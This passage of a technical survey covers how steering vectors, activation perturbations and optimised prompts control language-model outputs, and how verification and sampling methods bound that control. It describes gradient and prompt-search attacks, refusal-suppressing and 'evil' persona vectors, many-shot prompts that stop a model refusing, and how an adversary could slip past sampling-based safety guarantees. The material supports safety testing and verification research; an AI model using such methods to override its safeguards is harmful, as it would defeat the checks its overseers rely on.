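In such a test, each word the model writes also helps it predict the next. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed this help. Their input is one trained vector followed by copies of a second one, and the model has to predict all the tokens in a single pass without receiving any of the text. When they repeated a single vector at every position instead, the model got only 45% of tokens right, even for two-token texts.

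The table gives the longest recovered texts, in tokens.

| Model | One vector, books | One vector, random words | Two vectors in one pass, books | Two vectors in one pass, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 128 | 90 |
| Pythia-410M | 96 | 72 | 167 | 92 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 128 | 90 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 128 | 141 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 362 | 256 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 512 | 362 |
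| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 724 | 512 |

For one vector and random words, the figures for the four Pythia models are of the same order as Fort's (36, 70, 128 and 105). The 2.8B model again does little or no better than the 1.4B model. The random words are easier targets than Fort's random tokens because many words consist of several tokens, and the first tokens of a word make the rest more predictable.

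On Llama-3.1-8B, a vector can hold twice as many tokens of a book as of random words, but nearly the same amount of information. Kuratov and colleagues measure this information as the reduction in the number of bits the model needs to encode the text once it has the vector. The reduction was 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 for random words. The token counts differ because the vector has to supply only what the model would not have predicted by itself. Tarasov and colleagues found the same pattern for individual tokens. In four models, tokens with a lower probability under the unperturbed model tended to take more optimisation steps to add, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.59. A perturbation can therefore dictate a longer answer if the unperturbed model already gives that answer's tokens a high probability.

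Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as it does with *a* in Fort's law. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector. Access to every layer increases capacity further. Tarasov and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and recovered 8,192 tokens without error, the longest text that fit in memory.

The number of tokens also depends on which layer is perturbed, because the later layers have to turn the vector into a sequence. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained these shortened models. One input vector could then dictate 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 in the full 36-layer model. In SmolLM2-1.7B, however, one vector could dictate more tokens with eight layers than with all 24, possibly because of the retraining.

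Subramani and colleagues varied the layer at which they perturbed a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. They scored the output from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the target sentence. A vector added in the middle layers at every position scored 100, and one added just before the output matrix scored 7. The low score makes sense because a constant vector at the end of the network favours the same tokens at every step and cannot specify their order.

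### When one wrong token ruins the rest

The figure of 1,568 tokens comes from teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct preceding tokens at every position. In free generation, the model receives its own output instead, so one early mistake can cause errors in everything after it. Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors for three Llama models to about 99% accuracy under teacher forcing, with the errors mostly in the first two tokens. In free generation, these vectors reproduced less than 1% of the text. Even vectors with 99.96% accuracy on 1,568 tokens reproduced only 40% of the text on average.

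Their own method adds the text one token at a time, optimising the vector after each addition until every token so far is the most probable at its position. It stops when it can't achieve this within a fixed number of steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an average of 1,438 tokens. When they restricted the vector to a learned 256-dimensional subspace, which makes the optimisation easier, the average rose to 1,697.

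These results still use teacher forcing, though now with no errors. Tarasov and colleagues also list 100% accuracy for free generation, but their appendix reports 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The lower accuracy is due to rounding. Their method accepts a token if its logit is the highest by any margin. Generating a text token by token adds numbers in a different order from processing it all at once, which changes the logits very slightly and can reverse a near-tie. Perfect reproduction therefore requires decoding with the same arithmetic as in training.

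A larger margin solves this problem. When every token had to lead by at least 1 logit, and training put extra weight on tokens that fell short, free generation made no errors, but the average length fell to 700 tokens, or 843 with the subspace. These figures are more realistic than 1,568 for a perturbation that has to work on someone else's software.

### What a norm limit would change

Fort reports no norms and lists size-limited perturbations as future work. His settings allow large perturbations. He used the Adam optimiser, which changes each coordinate by at most about the learning rate per step. With a rate of 0.1 and 300 steps, each of Pythia-1.4B's 2,048 coordinates could move by up to about 30, which allows a norm of up to about 1,360. The actual norms may have been much smaller. Kuratov and colleagues also set no limit on perturbation size.

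An unconstrained search can find a far larger vector than the text requires, so knowing the norms of the solutions would not show how large they have to be. Tarasov and colleagues ran their method at several learning rates from the same starting vector. The solutions at the highest rate were 15 to 43 times as far from the start as those at the lowest, depending on the model. Yet the solutions for the same text were about equally good, with information gains that varied by less than 2%.

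Longer texts need more precise vectors. In four models, Tarasov and colleagues measured the area where accuracy exceeded 90% in a two-dimensional slice around the solutions. This area shrank about a hundredfold between the start of the process and the longest text, which corresponds to a tenfold smaller radius. The smallest useful step r in the covering bound therefore depends on text length.

By that bound, halving ε removes at most one bit per coordinate. The real loss could be much larger, because models have plateaus around real activations. If ε is too small for a perturbation to leave the plateau in any direction, the perturbation may not change a single token, even if a somewhat larger one could dictate dozens. Fort's law has no term for ε, so we can't use it to find where this transition happens.

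### How small shifts compound

Perturbations too weak to dictate a text can still change its probability, because small shifts add up over many tokens. Suppose that a perturbation moves each logit by at most η at every step. The log-probability of token i is z_i − ln Σ_j exp(z_j). Each of the two terms moves by at most η, so the log-probability moves by at most 2η. Summed over an answer of T tokens, the change is at most

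2Tη

With η = 0.05 and T = 200, this is 20, which permits a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million.

Only extremely improbable answers can come near this factor. The most effective shift raises the chosen token's logit by η and lowers all others by η. If the token has probability p, its log-probability then rises by about 2η(1 − p), which is small for a token that was already likely. For a 200-token answer whose tokens all have the same probability, the exact figures at η = 0.05 are:

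| Probability of each token | Probability of the answer | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 17,000 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 60 million |

Forcing a model to output random text takes much larger shifts. With Pythia's vocabulary, the log-probability of a random token is −10.8 or lower on average. Making such tokens nearly certain therefore requires an η of at least 5.4.

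For a behaviour, what counts is the combined probability of all the answers that show it. The bound KL ≤ R²/8 from the output layer applies here with R = 2η, so the divergence at each step is at most η²/2. Divergences add up over the steps, which gives at most Tη²/2 for whole answers, or 0.25 in the example. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to √(KL/2), and hence to

η√T / 2

In the example the bound is 0.35, so no behaviour's probability can change by more than 35 percentage points. For answers of 2,000 tokens the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

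This guarantee applies to sampling. Under greedy decoding, shifts of 0.05 can change the top token wherever its margin is below 0.1, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from different text.

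## Can a reachable set be computed with a guarantee?

A reachable set can be computed with a full guarantee only for small transformers and very small perturbations. For larger models or perturbations, researchers can prove that some outputs are reachable and sometimes that others are not, but they can't settle the rest.

Optimisation can prove that an output is reachable. A search such as Fort's gradient attack looks for a perturbation that produces a chosen output, and anyone can check a success by running the model with that perturbation. The outputs found this way form an inner bound on the reachable set. They all belong to the set, but it may contain others, because a failed search does not prove that an output is unreachable.

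To prove that an output is unreachable, we need an outer bound, a region that contains the whole reachable set. Bound propagation starts with all permitted perturbations and computes, layer by layer, a region that contains every activation they can cause. Outputs outside the final region are unreachable, but some inside it may be unreachable too, because the region at each layer usually also contains activations that no permitted perturbation can cause.

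Sampling means drawing perturbations or prompts at random and recording the outcomes. It supports statistical claims, for example that we have probably seen every outcome that occurs in at least 1% of random trials.

Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 2 logits. A search finds a perturbation that cuts the lead to 0.5, so a lead of 0.5 is reachable. Bound propagation proves that the lead can't fall below −1, so a lead of −1.5 is unreachable. Whether "no" can overtake "yes" remains unknown until someone finds a perturbation that makes the lead negative or proves that the lead can't fall below 0.

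### Multiplying Lipschitz constants

The simplest outer bound uses Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance. When one function feeds into another, their constants multiply (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*). If the layers above a perturbation have constants K₁, K₂ and so on, a perturbation of norm ε moves the final state by at most K₁K₂⋯ε.

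This product grows exponentially with depth. A block that adds its result to the residual stream has a constant of up to 1 + L, where L is the constant of the added part. With L = 0.5, 32 blocks give 1.5³², or about 430,000. If the leading token has a margin of 5 and its output row is a distance of 1 from the runner-up's, the final state must move by at least 5 before the runner-up can tie with it. The product therefore guarantees that the leading token stays ahead only for budgets below about 5/430,000, or 0.00001.

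Real blocks can have much larger limits than 1.5. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed limits of 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7 for the four blocks of a toy transformer with eight-dimensional activations. The product of these limits is about 57,000.

The product of the layers' constants is a loose bound because it is calculated as if the perturbation entered every layer in the direction that layer stretches most. For example, a layer diag(1.2, 0.5) followed by a layer diag(0.5, 1.2) gives a product of 1.44, since each has a constant of 1.2, but together the two layers shrink every vector to 0.6 of its length.

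### Attention has no global constant

For self-attention, Kim and colleagues proved that no finite constant works for all inputs. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token's activation is a single number. The output at position i is then a weighted average of all the numbers x_j, with weights given by the softmax of a·x_i·x_j. If x_i is 0, all N weights are equal, and the output at position i changes with x_i at the rate

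a·Var(x) + 1/N

where Var(x) is the variance of the N numbers. With a = 1, this rate is 67 for the inputs 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. Since the variance can be as large as we like, so can the rate.

Normalisation before each attention layer keeps the inputs below some norm R, which makes a finite bound possible. For the masked attention in models that write text, where each token sees only earlier ones, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the constant of one attention head is at most

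√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

Here n is the number of tokens, V is the matrix that produces the values, A combines the query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. The bound grows like √n. To see why, suppose all n tokens attend to the same one. Shifting that token shifts all their outputs equally, and the norm of n equal shifts is √n times the norm of a single shift.

Castin and colleagues constructed inputs whose sensitivity does grow like √n. On ordinary text of up to 100 tokens, they measured slower growth, close to n^(1/4), in pretrained BERT models and in a GPT-2 with random weights. In pretrained GPT-2, sensitivity could grow faster than √n, probably because the model's normalised activations were larger in longer texts, so R grew along with n.

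The bound is large even for a single head. Castin and colleagues used R = 15.5 to match the size of real activations in one BERT model. With that R, and with ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ both equal to 1, the bound for a text of 100 tokens would be about 4,200. The normalisation step needs its own bound because it can stretch a perturbation by a factor of about √d/‖x‖ when the activation x is short.

A bound can be tighter if it accounts for how attention is distributed across tokens. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derive a bound that includes the softmax covariance of the attention weights at each position. This matrix is close to zero when one token receives nearly all the attention or when many tokens share it evenly. On a vision transformer, their bound was tighter than earlier ones. However, it applies to the slope at one input, so a guarantee for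 a ball of perturbations requires the bound's maximum over that ball.

### One attention product, step by step

Tighter methods follow the set of possible values through each operation. The hardest operation in attention is the product of a query and a key, because the perturbation affects both factors.

Suppose a perturbation α between −1 and 1 changes one query coordinate to q = 2 + α and the matching key coordinate to k = 3 − α. Their product is 6 + α − α², which ranges from 4 to 6.25. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for q and k depending on the same α. It uses only their separate ranges, 1 to 3 for q and 2 to 4 for k, so it gives a range of 2 to 12 for the product.

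Linear relaxation encloses the product between two planes. Because q is at least 1 and k at most 4, (q − 1)(4 − k) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

qk ≤ 4q + k − 4

The right-hand side equals 7 + 3α, which is at most 10. The opposite corner gives another valid plane. Since (3 − q)(k − 2) cannot be negative either, qk ≤ 2q + 3k − 6, and the right-hand side here equals 7 − α, which is at most 8. Any weighted average of the two planes is also valid, and one quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second gives an upper bound of 7. A similar plane from below gives a lower bound of 4.

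*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents two new methods that use this freedom. One chooses between the planes by a quick rule, and the other uses gradient descent to adjust the weights for every product in the network until the proof succeeds or time runs out. The standard method, which Shi and colleagues published in 2020, always uses the first plane.

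Zonotopes keep α as a variable. A zonotope is a set of vectors, each equal to a fixed centre plus fixed vectors multiplied by shared variables between −1 and 1. Polynomial zonotopes also allow terms such as α², so they can represent 6 + α − α² exactly. Bounding this expression term by term gives a range of 4 to 7, the same as the best mixture of planes.

| Method | Range of the product |
|---|---|
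| exact | 4 to 6.25 |
| intervals | 2 to 12 |
| first plane | 4 to 10 |
| second plane | 4 to 8 |
| best mixture of planes | 4 to 7 |
| polynomial zonotope, term by term | 4 to 7 |

Polynomial zonotopes help when we compare two keys. Let the other key be k′ = 2.5 − α, so that its product with the query is 5 + 0.5α − α². Subtracting this from the first product cancels the α² terms and leaves 1 + 0.5α, which is at least 0.5, so the first key always gets more attention. With planes, we can only prove that the difference is at least −1, which doesn't show which key gets more attention. Zhang and colleagues prove that treating the quadratic part exactly never gives looser bounds than linear relaxation.

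They also use the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose there are three weights, and we know only that the first is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. The minimums sum to 1, so each weight must equal its minimum, and the first exceeds the second by 0.2. Without the sum constraint, the ranges would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

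### Through all the layers

Exact products become too large to handle as depth increases, because multiplying two 100-term expressions produces 10,000 terms. Verifiers therefore merge the smallest terms into independent error ranges, and those ranges accumulate. In the toy transformer, propagating zonotopes layer by layer at ε = 0.005 certified the most-attended token in 12.5% of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth.

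To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues treat the layers below the one they are studying as a single function. They approximate this function linearly with its Jacobian at the unperturbed activation, the same method that turns a ball into an ellipsoid, and add an error term for curvature. If the error term is large enough, the result is a true outer bound.

A valid error term must cover the largest change in the Jacobian anywhere in the permitted region. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate this change from 30 sampled points and multiply the result by a safety factor of 1.5. They derive a proven bound on the error, but in the toy transformer it was 75 to 2,000 times larger than the estimate. The existence of this larger bound doesn't preserve the guarantee, although they argue that it does, because the smaller estimate could still be too low.

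In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on the fourth layer of the toy transformer, their method certified 34 of 40 cases at ε = 0.005, but an attack changed the most-attended token in 8 of the 40. So at least two certificates are wrong, unless the published figures contain an error. In an earlier test on GPT-2 with a factor of 1.5, attacks changed two predictions that the method had certified. After they raised the factor to 2, they found no such cases in 150 trials on GPT-2.

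### What verifiers handle in 2026

Their largest test of a complete model used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Every coordinate of every token embedding could change by up to ε, and the method had to show that the most probable next token remained more probable than all 50,256 others. An attack then searched for a perturbation that made another token the most probable. The table gives the share of the 50 texts with each outcome at each value of ε.

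| ε (maximum norm) | Certified as unchanged | Changed by the attack | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 10% | 50% |

These budgets are tiny. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a budget of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other one. Steering vectors as long as the activation, like those in *VERS*, far exceed these budgets.

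The open cases at 0.002 come mostly from improbable tokens. Computing a Jacobian for every logit would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues do it only for the 20 most probable tokens. The method certifies 90% of texts against those 20 alone. For the other tokens, they take the largest shift of the final state in 20 random perturbations, double it as a safety margin, and multiply it by the norm of each token's output row.

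A factor of 2 may be too small. Wang and colleagues' measurements of effective rank at layer 3 of the same model imply that the most effective direction causes at least 42 times the KL divergence of an average one. Since divergence grows with the square of the logit shift, this corresponds to a shift about 6.5 times as large. The attacks found no wrong certificate, but the figures of 98%, 92% and 40% are well-tested estimates and have not been proven.

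The plane-based methods of Liu and colleagues do not rely on sampled error terms, but they were tested on smaller models and narrower perturbations. The 1,400 test tasks perturb the embedding of a single word in sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and in TinyBERT, which has four. Most of the classifiers use a simplified normalisation that does not divide by the standard deviation. On six-layer models, the optimised mixture of planes certified budgets up to 3.6 times as large as the standard method did, but on one of the two datasets it took an average of 973 seconds per task, compared with 11 for the standard method. The quick rule took 13 seconds and certified budgets up to 1.8 times as large as the standard method did.

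The computation required also rises steeply with model width. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues certified that the most-attended token in the second layer would not change in 41% of cases at ε = 0.0005, taking about 45 minutes per text. The attack failed to change the token in 91% of cases, so about half of all cases were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Neither group certified a model with billions of parameters.

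A perturbation nearer the output should be easier to certify because it passes through fewer layers. At the last layer, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the top-ranked token can be computed exactly.

### Certifying what an attention head does

The same tools can test claims about how a model works. Interpretability researchers often describe an attention head by what it does on particular texts, and a certificate can show whether that description still holds when the activations change slightly.

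Zhang and colleagues checked two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had labelled duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, head 10 showed this pattern in all 60 and head 1 in 36. At ε = 0.0005, the method certified that the pattern holds under every permitted perturbation in all 60 sentences for head 10, but in only one for head 1. At 0.001, it still certified the pattern for head 10 in 95% of sentences, and at 0.002 it certified neither head in any sentence.

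The first layer has no earlier layers to approximate, so these certificates are proofs. A pattern may still hold without a certificate, but the bounds at this layer are nearly tight. Across first-layer heads at ε = 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases and the attack left 72.7% unchanged. Head 1's low score is therefore probably due to a fragile pattern rather than a loose bound.

Such a certificate covers only the attention pattern. The next token can still change because the perturbation also affects other heads and the MLPs.

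### A guarantee from random samples

Bound propagation requires access to the weights and takes too much computation for large models, but GenCtrl, a framework by Cheng and colleagues, requires only the ability to run the model. GenCtrl treats a conversation as a control system whose inputs can be prompts, steering vectors or anything else a user or developer can vary. The reachable set of a starting context contains every score that some sequence of inputs can produce after a given number of turns.

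To estimate this set, we divide the possible scores into N bins and choose a probability distribution from which to draw inputs. A bin counts only if its probability under that distribution is at least p. Cheng and colleagues prove that the samples include every such bin with probability at least 1 − δ if their number m satisfies

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

If a bin has probability p or more, the chance that all m samples miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance that the samples miss at least one such bin is at most N(1 − p)^m, and requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the logarithmic term.

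With 20 bins, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this term is 596.1, so 597 samples are enough. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the model or on how sharply its output responds. Using 200 bins instead of 20 raises it only to 826, but lowering p to 0.001 with 20 bins raises it to 5,989.

The theorem also requires at least one sample per bin, which limits how detailed an estimate can be. Five attributes with 20 bins each would make 3.2 million combinations, although many might never occur. For complicated outputs, Cheng and colleagues recommend coarse categories such as safe and unsafe.

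Estimating controllability requires a second round of sampling, over starting contexts. A bin belongs to the α-controllable set if at least a fraction 1 − α of contexts can reach it with probability p or more. To estimate this set, we sample several contexts, estimate the reachable set of each and keep only the bins that appear in all of them. With α = 0.1, a failure probability of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.05 for wrongly included bins, the theorem requires 57 contexts.

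The total number of samples needed is higher than these figures because all 57 reachable sets have to be right at once. If each estimate had a 5% chance of error, the overall confidence would be only about 5%. Reducing each estimate's chance of error to 0.1% takes 986 samples per context, or about 56,000 in total, and gives an overall confidence of 90%.

### What GenCtrl found

Cheng and colleagues used prompts in their experiments. In the main experiment, they asked three language models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, to write stories with a given formality score between 0 and 1. A neural network scored each story, and the next prompt gave the model that score and the requested one.

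Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models could reach the full range within five turns, and all tended to produce formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Feedback often made the models overshoot the target.

A model that can reach every score may still not produce the one requested. In tests on Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the range, but even the largest missed the requested formality score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

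Results also varied with the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly controllable when asked for even or odd numbers or for strings of a given length. Image generators did worse. When asked for a given number of objects, from 0 to 20, the best one had a median error of 3.5, and none could reliably put an object in a requested place.

These results depend on the prompts, and Cheng and colleagues state that a guarantee does not carry over to a different distribution of inputs. They checked by hand that the requested formality scores, including 0 and 1, are reachable with some input, so a gap in a model's estimated range doesn't show that the model can't produce text with the missing scores.

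Amo Alonso, who also co-wrote GenCtrl, and Pavone include the same conversation loop in a broader framework. Conversation is the slowest of its four nested processes, above token generation, the passage through the layers and the mixing of information between tokens. Someone who controls only the conversation can see the outputs but cannot read or change the model's internal state, and the two conclude that control at this level has to rely on data rather than formulas.

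### The perturbation that sampling misses

For activation changes, the theorem's weak point is its threshold p, which excludes outcomes that are rare under the chosen sampling distribution. An adversary could still cause one of these outcomes, because doing so takes only one perturbation that works.

Suppose a model with 4,096-dimensional activations gives a harmful answer only if the perturbation has a cosine of at least 0.1 with one particular direction. A random perturbation meets this condition with a probability of about 7 in 100 billion. The 597 samples would almost certainly miss it, and the theorem would require more than 80 billion samples to cover an outcome this rare. A gradient search might find the direction in a few steps.

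Cheng and colleagues write that a target outside the estimated set is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. That claim is too strong unless "unreachable" means "has a probability below p". If answers are divided only into safe and unsafe, the theorem requires 368 samples at the same p and δ. If none of them is unsafe, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of random inputs lead to an unsafe answer. But if the true rate were just under 1%, even an attacker who drew random inputs from the same distribution would need only about 100 attempts on average to get an unsafe answer.

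The theorem allows any distribution, so we could make the test harder by starting a gradient attack from random points and treating each finished attack as one sample. If 368 such attacks all failed, we could be 95% confident that this attack succeeds from fewer than 1% of starting points, though a different attack might still succeed.

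## Can a prompt reach what an activation perturbation reaches?

A prompt can often produce the same behaviour as an activation perturbation, but almost never the same activations. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many sets of activations, whereas a perturbation can vary activations continuously.

There are still many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token carries 16 bits, as much as one 16-bit coordinate of an activation. There are about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens, and a prompt of 4,096 tokens carries as many bits as an activation with 4,096 such coordinates.

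### What ten tokens can do

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines the reachable output set of a context x₀ as all token sequences that the model generates directly after x₀, under greedy decoding, when some prompt u is placed before it. The prompt may not simply supply the output. Limiting u to k tokens gives a smaller set, so prompt length has the same role as ε does for perturbations.

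*What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting* tests whether a prompt can make a model output a particular next token, using Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b with contexts from Wikipedia. For prompts of four to ten tokens, it searches with greedy coordinate gradient, which uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token and keeps the best one it tries.

| Target token | Reached with up to ten prompt tokens |
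|---|---|
| the actual next token, 5,000 contexts | over 97% in every model |
| the 75 most probable tokens, 25 contexts | at least 85% in every model |
| drawn evenly from the whole probability ranking | 46% (Falcon-7b) |

In the last test, the length of the successful prompts hardly depended on how probable the target token had been. Some of the least probable tokens needed prompts of four tokens or fewer. The 46% is close to Fort's result on a smaller model, where replacing about 12 tokens gave a 50% chance of producing a random target token.

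These figures are inner bounds, so some of the remaining tokens may be reachable too, although Bhargava and colleagues call them unreachable. There are 10⁴⁸ prompts and only 65,536 targets, so a shortage of prompts does not explain the gap. A perturbation just before the final normalisation does better. In a model without output biases, it can make any token rank first that is able to do so at all, with a budget barely above the activation's norm.

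Later measurements, such as the formality tests by Cheng and colleagues, concern behaviours rather than single tokens. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that Gemma3-4B covered barely half of the formality range without examples in the prompt. Those tests did not search for the best prompt, so optimised prompts might cover more of the range.

### A limit set by attention

Bhargava and colleagues also prove an outer bound for a single self-attention layer. Take one position in x₀. Let g be the sum of its exponentiated attention scores over the context, and y₀ its attention output without a prompt. Adding k prompt tokens with exponentiated scores b_j and value vectors v_j changes the output to

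y = (g·y₀ + Σ_j b_j v_j) / (g + Σ_j b_j)

To reach a target y*, the prompt must cancel the part of y₀ that is perpendicular to y*. If no b_j exceeds B and no value vector is longer than S, the prompt can cancel a length of at most kBS/g, so it cannot reach any target that requires more.

For example, suppose S is 1 and 100 context tokens all have a score of zero, so g is 100. If prompt tokens can have scores up to 2, B is e², or about 7.4, and each token can cancel 0.074. Cancelling a length of 1 then takes at least 14 tokens. If scores can go up to 10, B is about 22,000, and the bound doesn't rule out cancelling the same length with a single token. The theorem therefore rules out little when attention can be sharp. It also concerns an exact output vector of one layer, whereas many different vectors lead to the same next token.

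A 2026 review by Nosrati and colleagues also combines an inner bound from optimised prompts with an outer bound from this theorem. The formula points to a difference between prompts and activation perturbations. As the text gets longer, g grows and each prompt token has less influence within the layer, whereas a vector added to every activation is not reduced by such a denominator.

### Different prompts give different activations

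Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that any two different prompts give different activations at the last token, with probability 1 over the random initial weights. A map that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

The proof uses the fact that transformers with smooth MLPs are real-analytic, meaning that a Taylor series reproduces the function near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For two different prompts, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last activations when the model has weights θ. D is also real-analytic, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which it is not zero. The weights for which D is zero therefore have no volume, and random initialisation has zero probability of choosing them. A step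 of gradient descent is also real-analytic and can't map a region with volume into a set without volume, so training preserves injectivity.

"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" reports billions of comparisons on six models, none of which found two prompts with the same activation. The paper's algorithm, SipIt, can recover a prompt from its activations at one layer. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token and moves to the next position.

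The theorem assumes exact real numbers, and at finite precision it can't hold for all prompts. An activation of 4,096 16-bit coordinates has at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are more prompts of 4,097 tokens than that, so some must share a last activation. Near-collisions still seem rare at full precision. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found activations of different prompts within 0.01 of each other only in early layers. When the activations had only 4 bits per number, near-collisions occurred at every depth and rose sharply in the last third of the layers.

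Injectivity also depends on the input being text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that when arbitrary vectors are allowed as input, an input that reproduces a model's output need not resemble the original.

### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, by Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, uses the same method to compare steered activations with the activations that prompts produce. In their setting, a developer adds the same vector v to the activation at every token position of one layer.

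The first case is a random steering vector v. At the first token, the steered activation is the natural activation plus v. For another prompt to match it, v would have to equal one of finitely many differences between natural activations, and a random vector almost surely equals none of them. The real-analytic argument extends this result to later positions.

Developers compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors are not random. If natural activations were whole numbers, for example, the difference between two averages could also be a whole number, and steering could produce another natural activation. Mishra and colleagues rule this out for difference-of-means vectors. Such a vector is a real-analytic function of the weights, so for each pair of prompts they only need to construct one set of weights where the steered and natural activations differ.

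This proof assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a group. Mishra and colleagues write that all practical datasets meet this condition, but chat templates put the same tokens at the start of every prompt. The theorem probably still holds, because tokens common to both groups cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

An adversary could choose v to be exactly the difference needed to match another prompt's activation at one position, but the same v then almost surely fails to produce a match at the next position. This result depends on v being the same at every position. An adversary who can add a different vector at each position could copy the activations of another prompt of the same length.

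Copying the effect of a longer prompt is harder, because later tokens can also attend to the extra tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows when perturbing an existing token can have the same effect as adding one. If the two tokens have exponentiated scores a₁ and a₂ and values v₁ and v₂, a single token with exponentiated score a₁ + a₂ and value (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂)/(a₁ + a₂) contributes the same to the attention output. A suitable perturbation gives the existing token this score and value if some direction changes its score without changing its value. The match is exact for one attention head and a family of activations that attend to the token. For other activations, the error is at most proportional to their distance from that family. The paper does not extend the result to a whole model.

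In practice, steering doesn't always achieve what prompts do. *Steer Like the LLM* found that popular steering methods do not reproduce how prompts affect activations. Its method, which sets the steering strength separately for each token, came closer, but prompting still worked better for complex instructions.

### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested their theorem on three small chat models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token with steered ones.

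They then took the nearest token at each position, which in most cases returned the original prompt. The model answered that prompt as if unsteered. The closest prompt SipIt could find therefore did not reproduce the steered model's behaviour, so a small distance between activations does not guarantee the same behaviour.

SipIt only searches prompts of the original length. Mishra and colleagues tried longer ones by adding up to 64 example exchanges, in which the steered model had complied, before the request. In Llama, more examples moved the activations further from the steered ones. Yet with 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, so a prompt produced similar behaviour through different activations. In a smaller test, Llama copied a steered answer word for word when the prompt contained it, but its activations still did not match the steered ones.

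### An exact match is not necessary

Mishra and colleagues' theorem rules out an exact match between steered activations and those produced by a prompt. A prompt could still come close, or could produce nearly the same output from quite different activations, so the theorem doesn't show that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", as they summarise it. They leave approximate matches to future work.

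Even if prompts reach almost no activation exactly, they could still come close to the rest, just as almost no real number is a fraction but every real number has fractions arbitrarily close to it. Prompts are finite in number, so they can't come arbitrarily close to every activation, but counting alone doesn't rule out a useful match. Covering a ball of radius ε to within ε/10 in 4,096 dimensions takes at least 10^4,096 points, or about 13,600 bits, which a prompt of 850 tokens can carry. Nobody has shown that models spread their activations so evenly, and the evidence for basins suggests that they don't. Matching a steered model at many positions would also take more bits.

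However, the prediction may not require closeness in every direction. Only a few directions have a strong effect through all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so most small differences in an early activation hardly affect the output. Under greedy decoding, if the leading token has a positive margin, every activation close enough to the steered one gives the same token. Those activations fill a region with volume, which prompts could still reach even if the activations they produce form a set without volume.

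*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) tested how closely a prompt can approximate a steering vector that makes a model answer in German. Akar recorded the steered activations in four layers, at fixed positions between the user's text and the answer, then used a gradient-guided search to find a string of tokens that brought the unsteered activations at those positions as close as possible to the recorded ones. The resulting strings reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. The equivalence was weaker for a vector that suppresses refusals. German is a favourable case, since a plain instruction can also make a model answer in German, but the result shows that a prompt can reproduce a steering vector's effect without matching its activations exactly.

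### What steering can show in a safety test

If steering makes a model misbehave, someone with access to its activations can cause that behaviour. To show that ordinary users can too, a tester has to find a prompt that causes it.

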